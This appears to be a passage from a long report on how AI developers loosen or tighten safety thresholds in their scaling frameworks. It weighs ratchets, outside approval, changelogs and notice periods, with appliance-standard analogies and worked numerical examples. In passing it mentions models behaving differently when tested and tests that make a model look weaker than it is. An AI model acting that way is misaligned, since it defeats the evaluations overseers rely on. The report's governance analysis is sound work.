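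Appliance standards can also rest on mistaken forecasts. In 2016 DOE estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy over 30 years. In 2021 it cut the estimate by about a third, to 0.25 quads. If new figures showed that an existing standard was no longer worth its cost, DOE could not loosen it. Some proposals would let DOE revoke standards, and the Congressional Research Service counts the chance to undo such standards as a benefit.

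Defenders of the clause can reply that mistakes can still be corrected, just not by DOE alone. Manufacturers have 60 days to challenge a new standard in court, and Congress can revoke one at any time. This reply is weaker for a voluntary AI framework, because no legislature stands above the developer's board. Either nobody can loosen a mistaken threshold, or the board can repeal the one-way rule and then loosen any threshold. Mistakes are also more likely, since developers write many thresholds for abilities that no model yet has.

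### Reasons to start low

If a developer can never loosen a threshold, it has a reason to start with a very loose one. The one-way rule in the earlier worked example started at 0.5, but a developer that could choose the starting value would pick the loosest threshold it might ever want, then tighten it to its preferred value once it knew more. The result would be the same as under free revision. A one-way rule therefore needs someone other than the developer to set or approve the starting value.

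The developer may also hide how well it can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980. The usual example is a factory manager whose target rises whenever he beats it, so he avoids beating it by much.

Anthropic's promise about its weapons safeguards could discourage experiments if every improvement became the new minimum. A team that built a stronger classifier without knowing how many harmless requests it would block might hesitate to try it if the company could never go back. Using the original classifiers as the minimum would avoid this problem but let the company give up later improvements.

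The Paris Agreement on climate change is a partial test of whether countries start with weak commitments when later ones are expected to be stricter. Each country chooses its own first pledge, and under the agreement's progression clause, each new pledge should go further than the last. That gives governments a reason to start low. But the agreement sets no penalty for missing a pledge, so a government can also win praise for an ambitious pledge and then fall short. Nobody can observe what countries would have pledged without the clause, so a modest first pledge doesn't prove that a government was holding back.

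The Roadmap goals resemble Paris pledges, since Anthropic can miss a goal without having to stop work. A company would have a much stronger incentive to start with a lenient threshold if crossing it could force the company to pause.

The appliance programme suggests that the ratchet effect can also delay the publication of new standards. DOE officials signed four new standards in 2016, but the department did not publish them until January 2020, after a court ordered it to. Under the 2004 decision, DOE could not weaken a standard once it was published, so an administration that disliked these four had a reason to hold them back. The Congressional Research Service doesn't say whether that was the motive.

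Opponents of strict standards also have more reason to block a tightening that they cannot easily reverse. In July 2026 DOE proposed to treat a new standard as worthwhile only if it would cut a product's energy use by 10% or save at least 2 quads over 30 years. A consumer advocate quoted in *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements* (Walton, 2026) called the proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions". The Congressional Research Service has calculated that an earlier, different test of 0.3 quads would have stopped 14 of the 26 standards that DOE revised between 2013 and 2017, though those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved.

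### Changes with no clear direction

Enforcing a one-way rule requires knowing whether a change tightens or loosens the threshold. For air conditioner efficiency standards this is easy, because 12 is less than 13. For a threshold written in words, one method is to compare which models the old and new versions cover. The new version is tighter if it adds models and drops none, and looser if it drops models and adds none. If it does both, the change has no clear direction.

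Anthropic's threshold for advanced chemical and biological weapons is an example. When the company added it in March 2025, it covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. After several revisions, it now covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs manage without a world-leading specialist.

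A model that is excellent at planning experiments and analysing data but lacks a top specialist's judgment could greatly speed up a state programme that already employs such specialists. It would therefore cross the 2025 threshold but not the current one. Another model might have that judgment but be no faster than existing tools at routine work. It would add little to the state programme but could supply the judgment the smaller team lacks, so it might cross only the current threshold.

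Anthropic's revision would therefore remove the first model from the threshold's scope and add the second. This would be a loosening to someone who feared state programmes but a tightening to someone who feared small groups. Under a one-way rule, the board would have to decide which description was right, and it would have a stake in the answer.

The company could avoid the dispute by keeping the old threshold alongside the new one and applying the safeguards to any model that crossed either. No model would then escape the safeguards because a threshold was redefined, but old thresholds would accumulate. Anthropic has reworded its automated-research threshold twice since version 3.0, so it would now be testing models against three versions. It would eventually need a way to retire the worst ones, which is a form of loosening.

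### Making loosening harder or temporary

A softer rule would let a developer tighten a threshold on its own but require a harder procedure to loosen it. The *Energy Efficiency Reform Act of 2026*, a bill before the US Senate, would replace the appliance ratchet with a similar rule. DOE could adopt a less strict standard if it showed with "clear and convincing evidence" that the change was necessary for one of several listed reasons.

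As a model for AI, the bill has two weaknesses. DOE would be the first to judge whether its own evidence was good enough. The permitted reasons also include preventing an influx of "foreign market competitors", which has nothing to do with whether the original standard was mistaken. An AI developer with a similar rule could loosen its threshold because a rival was catching up, which is when the rationalization objection applies most strongly. A better rule would accept only evidence about the danger, such as a trial showing that a capability helps attackers less than the developer had assumed.

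The bill would also make tightening harder by ending the regular reviews and requiring at least ten years between the compliance dates of successive standards for a product. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for stricter standards, warns that the bill would make updates virtually impossible while giving the government new powers to weaken existing standards. By contrast, the combined rule described earlier lets a developer tighten a threshold at any time.

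Another option is to make some thresholds provisional, so that they lapse unless the developer renews them. This would have suited the autonomous replication threshold, which Anthropic set while it was still learning about the threats. If Anthropic had given the threshold a one-year term in September 2023, the term would have ended shortly before the company demoted it.

But a threshold that lapses by default can disappear because nobody got around to renewing it. In 2021 DOE reported that it had missed the deadlines for 25 of its regular reviews. If each standard had lapsed when its review was late, all 25 could have disappeared without anyone deciding they were too strict. A 2025 executive order tells American agencies to add similar expiry dates to certain regulations, and DOE cited the order when it announced its rollbacks.

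Putting an expiry date on a loosening would be safer than putting one on the threshold itself. Anthropic could have demoted the replication threshold for a year, after which the old requirement would have returned unless the company presented evidence for extending the change. The company could then relax a mistaken threshold without the risk that a mistaken loosening would become permanent through neglect. However, if Anthropic judged its own evidence, it could extend the loosening every year.

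## Outside approval before a threshold is loosened

Under outside approval, a developer can loosen a threshold only with the consent of a body it does not control. If such a body judged Anthropic's evidence, Anthropic would find it harder to extend a mistaken loosening year after year. Unlike a one-way rule, outside approval lets a developer correct a threshold that is too strict, but the developer must first convince someone who gains nothing from the change.

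### Who can loosen a threshold today

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (2026), the Trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, and can appoint a majority of the board. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026.

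Consultation means the board has to ask for the Trust's view but can approve a change the Trust opposes. With a veto, the Trust could keep the old threshold in force by refusing to agree. Anthropic's policy also doesn't require the company to publish the Trust's advice or give reasons for rejecting it. Directors may still listen carefully to a body that can appoint most of them. But the Trust would find it hard to use that power against a single amendment, which could take effect long before the board's membership changed.

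The Trust has more power over Anthropic's Risk Reports. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a report and approve the choice of reviewers, and formally required regular briefings for the Trust. A Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models also needs two approvals, one of them from the Trust.

Anthropic needs the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to proceed on the grounds that its rivals are proceeding, but it can redefine a threshold without that consent. The company could be tempted to make either decision for the same reason. Replacing "in consultation with the LTBT" with "and the LTBT" would be enough to give the Trust a veto over thresholds.

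Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory only once a model crosses the threshold for automated research. If the July 2026 rewording loosened that threshold, it also delayed compulsory review, and the Trust could only advise on the rewording. The Trust can still request a review, which limits the harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision on a proposed change to the chief executive or a designee. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, first reviews the change and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release, as OpenAI explained in February 2025. But a change goes ahead unless the directors act, so the power to reverse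 it is weaker than a requirement that they approve it first.

The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* names seven people or groups who may propose an update, all of them inside OpenAI. The company presents only "material" updates to its board-level bodies. Its current rules would also let it adopt the promised rewrite of the older framework without any outsider's agreement.

Neither company's rules amount to outside approval, though Anthropic's Trust comes closest. The developer mentioned earlier, which may raise its threshold if new evidence emerges, needs its own board's approval to do so but only "input" from outside advisers. According to Zhu's summary, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to explain their changes but not to get permission. Developers don't set the EU's compute threshold, so they cannot change it.

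### Auditing, commenting and approving

Companies often describe outside scrutiny without making clear how much power the outsider has. An auditor checks whether the developer followed its rules, a commentator says whether its reasoning is sound, and an approver decides whether the developer may go ahead. Anthropic has an arrangement of each kind, but none gives an outsider control over a threshold.

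| Role | Example at Anthropic | If the outsider objects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yearly review of compliance with the policy's main procedures | The company learns that it broke a rule |
| Comment | Outside review of Risk Reports | The company can go ahead despite the objection |
| Approval | The Trust's decision on Risk Reports that rely on rivals' risks | The report does not get the approval it needs |

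The yearly audit covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If Anthropic's board loosened a threshold far too much but consulted the Trust and published the new text on time, the auditor would have no breach to report.

Anthropic asks the reviewers of its Risk Reports whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its main claims, and how to reduce the risks further. Reviewers also assess whether the redactions are justified, and they may publish criticism of the company as long as they don't disclose confidential information. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Both the company and readers can learn a lot from such comments, but the company doesn't have to change anything in response.

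Outside comments often come too late to influence a decision. Experts were divided over OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework, and several praised the company on social media for publishing the update, according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI had already adopted the policy by then. Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

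Embedded evaluators, a newer form of scrutiny, have access like that of employees. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. They should find it much easier than an ordinary auditor to notice that a company is reworking a threshold just before a release. But their access doesn't give them the power to stop the company from loosening it.

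A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would let the US Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), thezvi quotes Cimino's explanation and rejects the draft, partly because it would override state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard. thezvi also reports that another critic, Nathan Calvin, thought the draft set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model.

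Under this plan, the government would have to show a court why a model should be stopped. Requiring outside approval to loosen a threshold would put the burden of proof on the developer, so the old threshold would stay if the evidence was unclear. This matters most in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The bill also deals with individual models rather than thresholds, so a developer could still loosen its own threshold without asking anyone.

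### Why permission should cost something

The earlier worked example can show what an approver adds. Suppose again that the developer always wants a threshold 0.2 looser than is best for society, and that a regulator has set the ceiling at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Society's expected loss, measured by squared error, is then 0.040.

Suppose the developer can ask an approver for permission to exceed the ceiling, and the approver agrees to every request. If asking adds nothing to the developer's own loss, the developer always gets the threshold it wants, and the loss is still 0.040. If each request adds 0.16 to the developer's own loss, it will ask only when the threshold it wants is more than 0.4 above the ceiling, because 0.4 squared is 0.16.

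The developer therefore asks only when it wants a threshold above 1.0, so the best threshold for society is above 0.8. In those cases the ceiling is too strict by more than 0.2, while the developer's choice is too loose by exactly 0.2. Society gains from each request, and the expected loss falls to 0.029, as low as under the best ceiling, even though the approver never refuses.

| What happens when the developer wants to exceed a ceiling of 0.6 | Society's expected loss |
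|---|---|
| It cannot | 0.040 |
| The approver agrees to every request, and asking is free | 0.040 |
| The approver agrees to every request, and each costs the developer 0.16 | 0.029 |
| The approver finds the best threshold for society and permits only that, and asking is free | 0.019 |

More generally, for a bias of b, the right price is 4b², and society's loss is then b² − 4b³/3 wherever the ceiling lies between b and 1 − b. A price on exceptions can thus make up for a badly placed ceiling, which is useful for AI thresholds because regulators know little about where a ceiling should be.

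A competent approver reduces the loss further, to 0.019, which is less than half the loss if the developer could never exceed the ceiling. The approver will not permit a threshold looser than the one that is best for society, so the developer has no reason to ask unless that threshold is above the ceiling.

The price has to suit the developer's bias, though. If the bias is 0.4, a price of 0.16 is too low. The developer asks for an exception whenever the best threshold is above 0.6, and an approver who always agrees raises society's loss from 0.075 to 0.117. Allowing no exceptions would be better than setting the price too low. Since nobody knows how biased developers are, a regulator shouldn't rely on the price alone, and the approver must be able to refuse.

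The type of burden a request places on the developer also matters. In the example, the burden hurts the developer but not society. A payment to fund independent safety research would come close to this, and so would the embarrassment of publishing the request and the evidence before getting an answer. A slow procedure may also discourage weak requests, but it's wasteful. If the delay hurts society as much as it hurts the developer, the total loss rises to 0.061, which is worse than allowing no exceptions.

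### Finding someone who can refuse

An approver can stop a bad change only if it is independent enough to refuse and knows enough to tell when it should. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a reasonable starting point for independence. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

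The rule about income is looser. Reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers could argue that it met this condition, yet it would have a strong reason to avoid a reputation for refusing approval.

Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, although the Trust must approve its choice. This is less worrying when reviewers only comment, because readers can compare the reviewers' arguments. If the same arrangement applied to approvals, a company might pick whoever seemed most likely to consent. A standing body with fixed terms, which the developer could not replace after a refusal, would be harder to influence.

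Even an independent approver depends on the developer for information, since the developer runs most of the tests and knows its models best. In the worked example, an approver who believed everything the developer said would be no better than one who agreed to every request. Anthropic's Trust has this problem because the company provides its briefings. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, but the regular updates on those reports go to the board.

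The Trust can check what it hears by requesting an outside review. The reviewers see almost everything, since redactions are allowed only where needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. Embedded evaluators could help even more if they reported directly to the approver, because they would also know about test results that the company had left out of its request.

Employees can also notice when a request is misleading, but fewer of Anthropic's staff now see the full evidence. Until July 2026 the company had to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely as the company grew. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves fewer people able to tell an approver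 that something is missing.

Qualified approvers are scarce. Anthropic wants reviewers who have significant experience testing for dangerous capabilities and understand how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They must also have no ties to the company. People who learned these skills at an AI developer may own shares in one. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews and calls its own approach an experiment. It allows different experts to review different parts of a report, which makes the shortage easier to manage.

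Anthropic's policy says that, in the long run, the best way to carry out its safety recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. It suggests that, until then, independent bodies could enforce standards by voluntary agreement. Anthropic could start by giving such a body a veto over its own thresholds.

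A company that accepts an outside veto might expect others to follow. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and a veto would burden a rival much more than most practices a recruit might mention. A competitor could also copy just the appearance of the practice by giving a vote to advisers it appoints.

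### How long approval would take

If a threshold really is too strict, society loses something every week it waits for approval. In the worked example, the competent approver's advantage disappears if the loss to society from each review exceeds about 0.053, the same loss as from a threshold that is wrong by 0.23.

Anthropic's timetable for reviewing Risk Reports suggests that outside review can practically be completed within about 37 days of the board and the Trust receiving a report. If OpenAI had needed approval to loosen its Critical threshold for Astra, a review on that timetable would have added more than a week to the 27 days before the model's release. The delay would have been expensive for the company, but Astra would have remained under the existing safeguards in the meantime. Courts are much slower. In the appliance dispute, about three years passed between the Department of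 Energy's first postponement and the 2004 judgment.

Anthropic's old autonomous replication threshold is a better test of outside approval because the threshold may have been mistaken. Keeping it could have caused a delay of about seven months. A 37-day review would have avoided most of that delay, and the company would have had to show an outside reviewer the evidence missing from its changelog.

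An outside approver should control the description of the threshold and leave the choice of tests to the developer, with evaluators watching for tests that make a model look weaker than it is. If the approver had to consent to every change in a test, it would be too slow. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. An outside body would be unlikely to keep up either.

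The approver could also settle some questions before they become urgent. When Anthropic set the replication threshold in 2023, before any model was close to it, the company and an outside body could have agreed that the threshold could be relaxed if specified experiments showed that such models posed little danger. Anthropic could then have made the change as soon as it had the results, and the approver would have checked only that they met the agreed standard. This works only for doubts that people can foresee, and many of Anthropic's later amendments dealt with problems it discovered through discussion.

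### Deciding which changes need approval

Anthropic amended its thresholds three times between April and July 2026. If only loosening a threshold requires outside approval, someone must decide which of those amendments did so, and it is unclear whether the May change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons loosened or tightened it.

The company's own labels are not a reliable guide to how much an amendment changes. On its policy page, Anthropic says that neither of the April clarifications significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog of its current policy, it also describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, but adds that the new wording of the automated-research threshold involved "some substantive changes". Both descriptions may be honest. But a company that could avoid review by calling an amendment a clarification would have a reason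 to use that word more often. OpenAI has similar discretion when it decides which updates are material enough to show its boards.

The developer should send every change to a threshold's wording to the approver, which would decide within a few days whether the change needed full review. Most corrections of style would pass at once. If the approver could not tell whether a change loosened the threshold, it would treat the change as a loosening. The developer could apply any stricter parts of a change immediately, but the old threshold would also stay in force until the approver decided.

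Public records of each amendment would let outsiders check how the approver used its power. Changes to the approval rule would also need outside approval, because a board that can repeal the rule on its own can avoid asking for consent.

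## Public records of amendments

An amendment log is a public record of what changed in a framework, when and why. Anthropic and OpenAI can loosen their frameworks without outside approval, so a log is often the public's best chance of learning that they have done so. If the companies agreed to require approval from an outside body, the log would let others judge whether that body was doing its job.

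### What an entry should contain

Anthropic wrote a fairly good entry on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard. It quoted the old exclusion for insiders, stated the new one, and explained why it thought the extra protection unnecessary. A reader can quickly tell that the standard became looser. But the company did not record who approved the change, or mention that it was about to release Claude Opus 4 under the standard.

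Each entry in a public record of amendments should include the old and new text, because a company's summary may omit an important change. It should give the date the change was decided and the date it takes effect. The stated reason should be specific enough to dispute. Outsiders can check a claim that an experiment found little danger, but they can do little to check a claim that new wording better reflects the company's intent. The entry should also name whoever approved the change and record any advice against it.

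Naming the models near the threshold would help most with the rationalization objection, because readers could then apply the old and new wordings to the same model. If the model crosses the threshold under both wordings or neither, the timing of the amendment matters little. If it crosses only under the old wording, the company's reason for the change deserves more scrutiny. A company that wants to keep an unreleased model secret could add the name to the record when it releases the model.

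Some details have to stay private. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. A developer could still publicly record that it had changed such a list and whether the change made the policy stricter or looser, and show the full text to an outside approver.

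### What the rules require

According to Zhu's summary, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to explain their revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also sets a publication rule for the company.

| Rule | What the developer must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days |
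| EU Code of Practice | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and a copy of the update for the EU's AI Office | Five business days for the AI Office's copy |
| Anthropic's policy | The new version and a record of the differences | The date the new version takes effect |

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to identify each commitment it has changed. SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined. Its 30-day deadline for publishing a justification is longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model and then publish its justification before the deadline.

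Unannounced deletions can have legal consequences, because a developer cannot violate a commitment it has already removed. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

Anthropic has slightly weakened its own rule for publishing changes. In version 2.2, it promised to publish a new version "before any changes take effect". It now promises to do so on or before the effective date, so readers may get no warning. Its changelog doesn't mention this amendment.

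### What developers leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in each revision had become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification.

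In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to break them. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, saying instead that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind changed a promise that safety cases "will be updated" to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to find out who is responsible.

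The old version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research described AI progress as substantially accelerating, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" without giving a multiple or a period. Zhu points out that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may be correcting a badly judged commitment, or may have changed only the public text. But they object that outsiders cannot tell these cases from real weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. They contrast the two companies with Anthropic, which published extensive reasoning when, in version 3.0, it dropped its commitment to pause.

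A company can explain a revision at length and still omit many of the changes. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks with what the developers published about each revision. Across eight revisions by six developers, he found 392 material changes, including new commitments. The developers clearly identified 140 (36%). For another 134 (34%), they named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not recognisably mention the remaining 118 (30%).

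The split between clear and partial mentions is uncertain because the AI models that checked Zhu's coding often classified those mentions differently. They agreed much more closely on which changes had no mention.

Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. This need not be deliberate, since people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they have added.

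Longer explanations were not much more complete. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to omit fewer, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. The most complete record is a redline, a copy of the document with every deletion and insertion marked. Zhu traced one in full, for Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. It showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three. But a redline also marks every correction of style, and it does not show which changes matter or whether they tighten or loosen the policy. A good log would therefore include both a redline and a list of the changes.

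Readers also need the old documents. Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. The changelog for its separate compliance framework describes four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. He also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file without giving it a new version number or address. Two of these replacements made material changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, monitors AI companies' policies for such unannounced edits.

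### Five versions of one threshold

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than any other threshold, so it is a good test of what readers can learn from the log. The table gives a shortened version of each revision and the reason Anthropic logged for it. The last column is this report's judgment.

| Version | Threshold | Logged reason | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
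| 2.0, October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development | Such models could speed up AI unpredictably and outpace the company's ability to assess risks | Tighter, because the threshold is new |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher level: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | To clarify which thresholds require more than ASL-3 | Unclear from the log |
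| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None in the log, which links to a post | Looser, because the lower level is gone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress is double what it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation | To reflect the company's underlying intent better | Mixed |
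| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much, and must seem likely to accelerate further | A constant or slowing pace of progress should not count | Looser |

The log is least helpful for version 3.0, which changed the policy most. Anthropic's entry for it is 21 words long, the shortest for any revision, while Zhu counted 86 material changes. The linked post explains the main decisions, which are based on the arguments for flexibility discussed earlier, but Zhu found 27 changes that Anthropic's account did not mention even in general terms. One removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, the only capability on that list was sophisticated cyberattacks.

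For version 2.0, Anthropic logged eleven changes and gave reasons for them. Zhu counted 79 material changes in that revision, 12 of which the company did not mention. Anthropic disclosed that it had removed a commitment to protect its models against two kinds of attack, but it did so under a heading that begins "Clarified", so a reader who skims the headings could miss the removal.

Anthropic published no redline for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, in which it created the research threshold, split it into two levels and removed the lower one. A redline would have had limited use for version 3.0, because the company rewrote almost everything. A table showing what became of each old commitment would have been better.

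The log also doesn't record how Anthropic dropped the numbers from the threshold. Before version 3.0, Anthropic measured progress by effective compute. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, with a further 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. Together these multiplied effective compute about 35-fold a year. Two years of such progress in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

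The estimate was rough, but anyone with data on the largest models could have checked it. Version 3.0 kept the period but dropped the figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the period as well and compares progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so the result depends on Anthropic's estimate. The company's 81-fold example of a doubling is not a forecast, so readers can't tell how far the new bar is from the old 1,000-fold one.

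Whether the April change loosened or tightened the threshold depends on how people had read version 3.0. Readers had told Anthropic that its wording could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace of progress. This is harder to double, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace at which AI improves. For anyone who had assumed the other meaning, the change loosened the threshold. But Anthropic also added a second way to meet it, which is to have models that could replace its research staff.

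### Why the July change was a loosening

The July text covers fewer cases than the April text. Suppose AI's fastest progress was 10 units a year before AI systems contributed much to research. Suppose also that progress is still 10 units a year because of their help, and would otherwise have slowed to 4.

Under the April wording, progress of 10 is more than double the expected 4, so the threshold could be met. The July wording keeps this condition and adds that progress must be double the earlier record of 10, so it would have to reach 20. Since July, Anthropic has also required that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead to" this.

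The change is nevertheless one of the best explained in the log. Anthropic said it would not count cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because progress may then continue at the same pace instead of taking off. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A critic can dispute this reasoning, for example by objecting that a company whose models supply more than half of its progress already needs stronger safeguards, even if the overall pace is steady.

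Anthropic did not log which models it was assessing at the time, so readers can't tell whether any of them met the April test but not the July one. If Anthropic now describes the threshold as met, as reported, the July change did not prevent that conclusion, which is some evidence against a self-serving motive for the change.

### The threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It logged the reason as "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the particular route to harm that worried it. In the entry, Anthropic did not explain what was wrong with the old wording or whether the new wording is stricter, but it published a redline so readers could compare the two.

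| | Before 26 May | After 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What counts as "otherwise" | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

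Compared with the 2025 wording, Anthropic loosened one part of the threshold and tightened another. The new threshold focuses on specialists, so it excludes models that only speed up an expert team. A model that could replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The fixed comparison with 2023 is an improvement because it prevents the accepted level of risk from rising gradually.

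The changelog has no entry for an earlier change to the same threshold. Until version 3.0, the weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.

As with the security standard, the date alone cannot show why Anthropic made the revision. Readers would have had much better evidence if the company had named the models it was testing at the time and reported how they performed against both the old and new wordings.

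### Does publicity prevent loosening?

A public log makes it easier to find where a company has weakened a commitment. It might also deter companies from doing so, but there is little evidence of this so far. In the revisions Zhu examined, developers failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before SB 53's duty to justify changes took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% afterward. When they changed an existing commitment, they weakened it 78% of the time before that date and 72% after. The revisions are few and come from different companies, so these differences may not be meaningful.

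Companies that explain their revisions do not seem to weaken their commitments any less. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, and by Zhu's figures it weakened about two-thirds of the commitments it changed. Among the developers that did publish accounts, the share was 78%. Anthropic's version 3.0 came with a long public defence, but 56 of its 60 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a section of recommendations. However, xAI is only one company, and some of these changes may have been improvements.

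Publicity may work better inside a company. The best evidence is Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 safeguards, in which colleagues objected to weakening a filter because they would have to explain it in the next public report. A log will have a similar effect only if staff expect people to read it closely and care about what they find, and vague entries give readers little to object to.

### Notice before a loosening

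Even a complete log of amendments comes too late if the company has already released the model. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard, argues that much of the value of a published policy comes from letting people comment on it in advance and press for a better one. A last-minute change leaves them no time to understand it and respond. He therefore considers a substantial weakening just before a policy applies somewhat bad by default, especially if the company doesn't explain it satisfactorily, though he accepts that a reasonable company might sometimes do it.

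A good reply is that people often learn most about a poorly understood risk just before the deadline, and an unbiased company could then rightly conclude that a lower standard is enough. On this view, a voluntary policy is useful mainly because it shows how a company currently thinks, which an outdated policy doesn't do.

A notice period for loosening a threshold, but not for tightening one, would take account of both points. The developer would publish the proposed wording and its reasons, wait a fixed time, and respond to the main objections before loosening the threshold. It could still loosen the threshold in response to late evidence, but not in the same week.

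Even two weeks' notice would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after publishing its amendment. The new standard would have applied from 28 May, or from 13 June with 30 days' notice. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release, or openly admit that it was departing from its policy. Outsiders would have learned more about its security from any of these than they did from the amendment.

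Comments can also improve the text. Within 37 days, readers found the ambiguity in version 3.0's research threshold and Anthropic published a correction. If the company had released a draft first, it could have fixed the wording before anyone had to rely on it. American agencies already have to consult the public this way, as the court ruling on the stove standard showed.

The drawback of a notice period is that a threshold that is too strict stays in force for longer. With a 30-day period this drawback is modest, and it would largely disappear if an outside approver reviewed the change at the same time. A 30-day comment period would fit within the roughly 37 days Anthropic already allows for outside review of a Risk Report, and the approver could read the public's objections before deciding.

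## Ways round a revision rule

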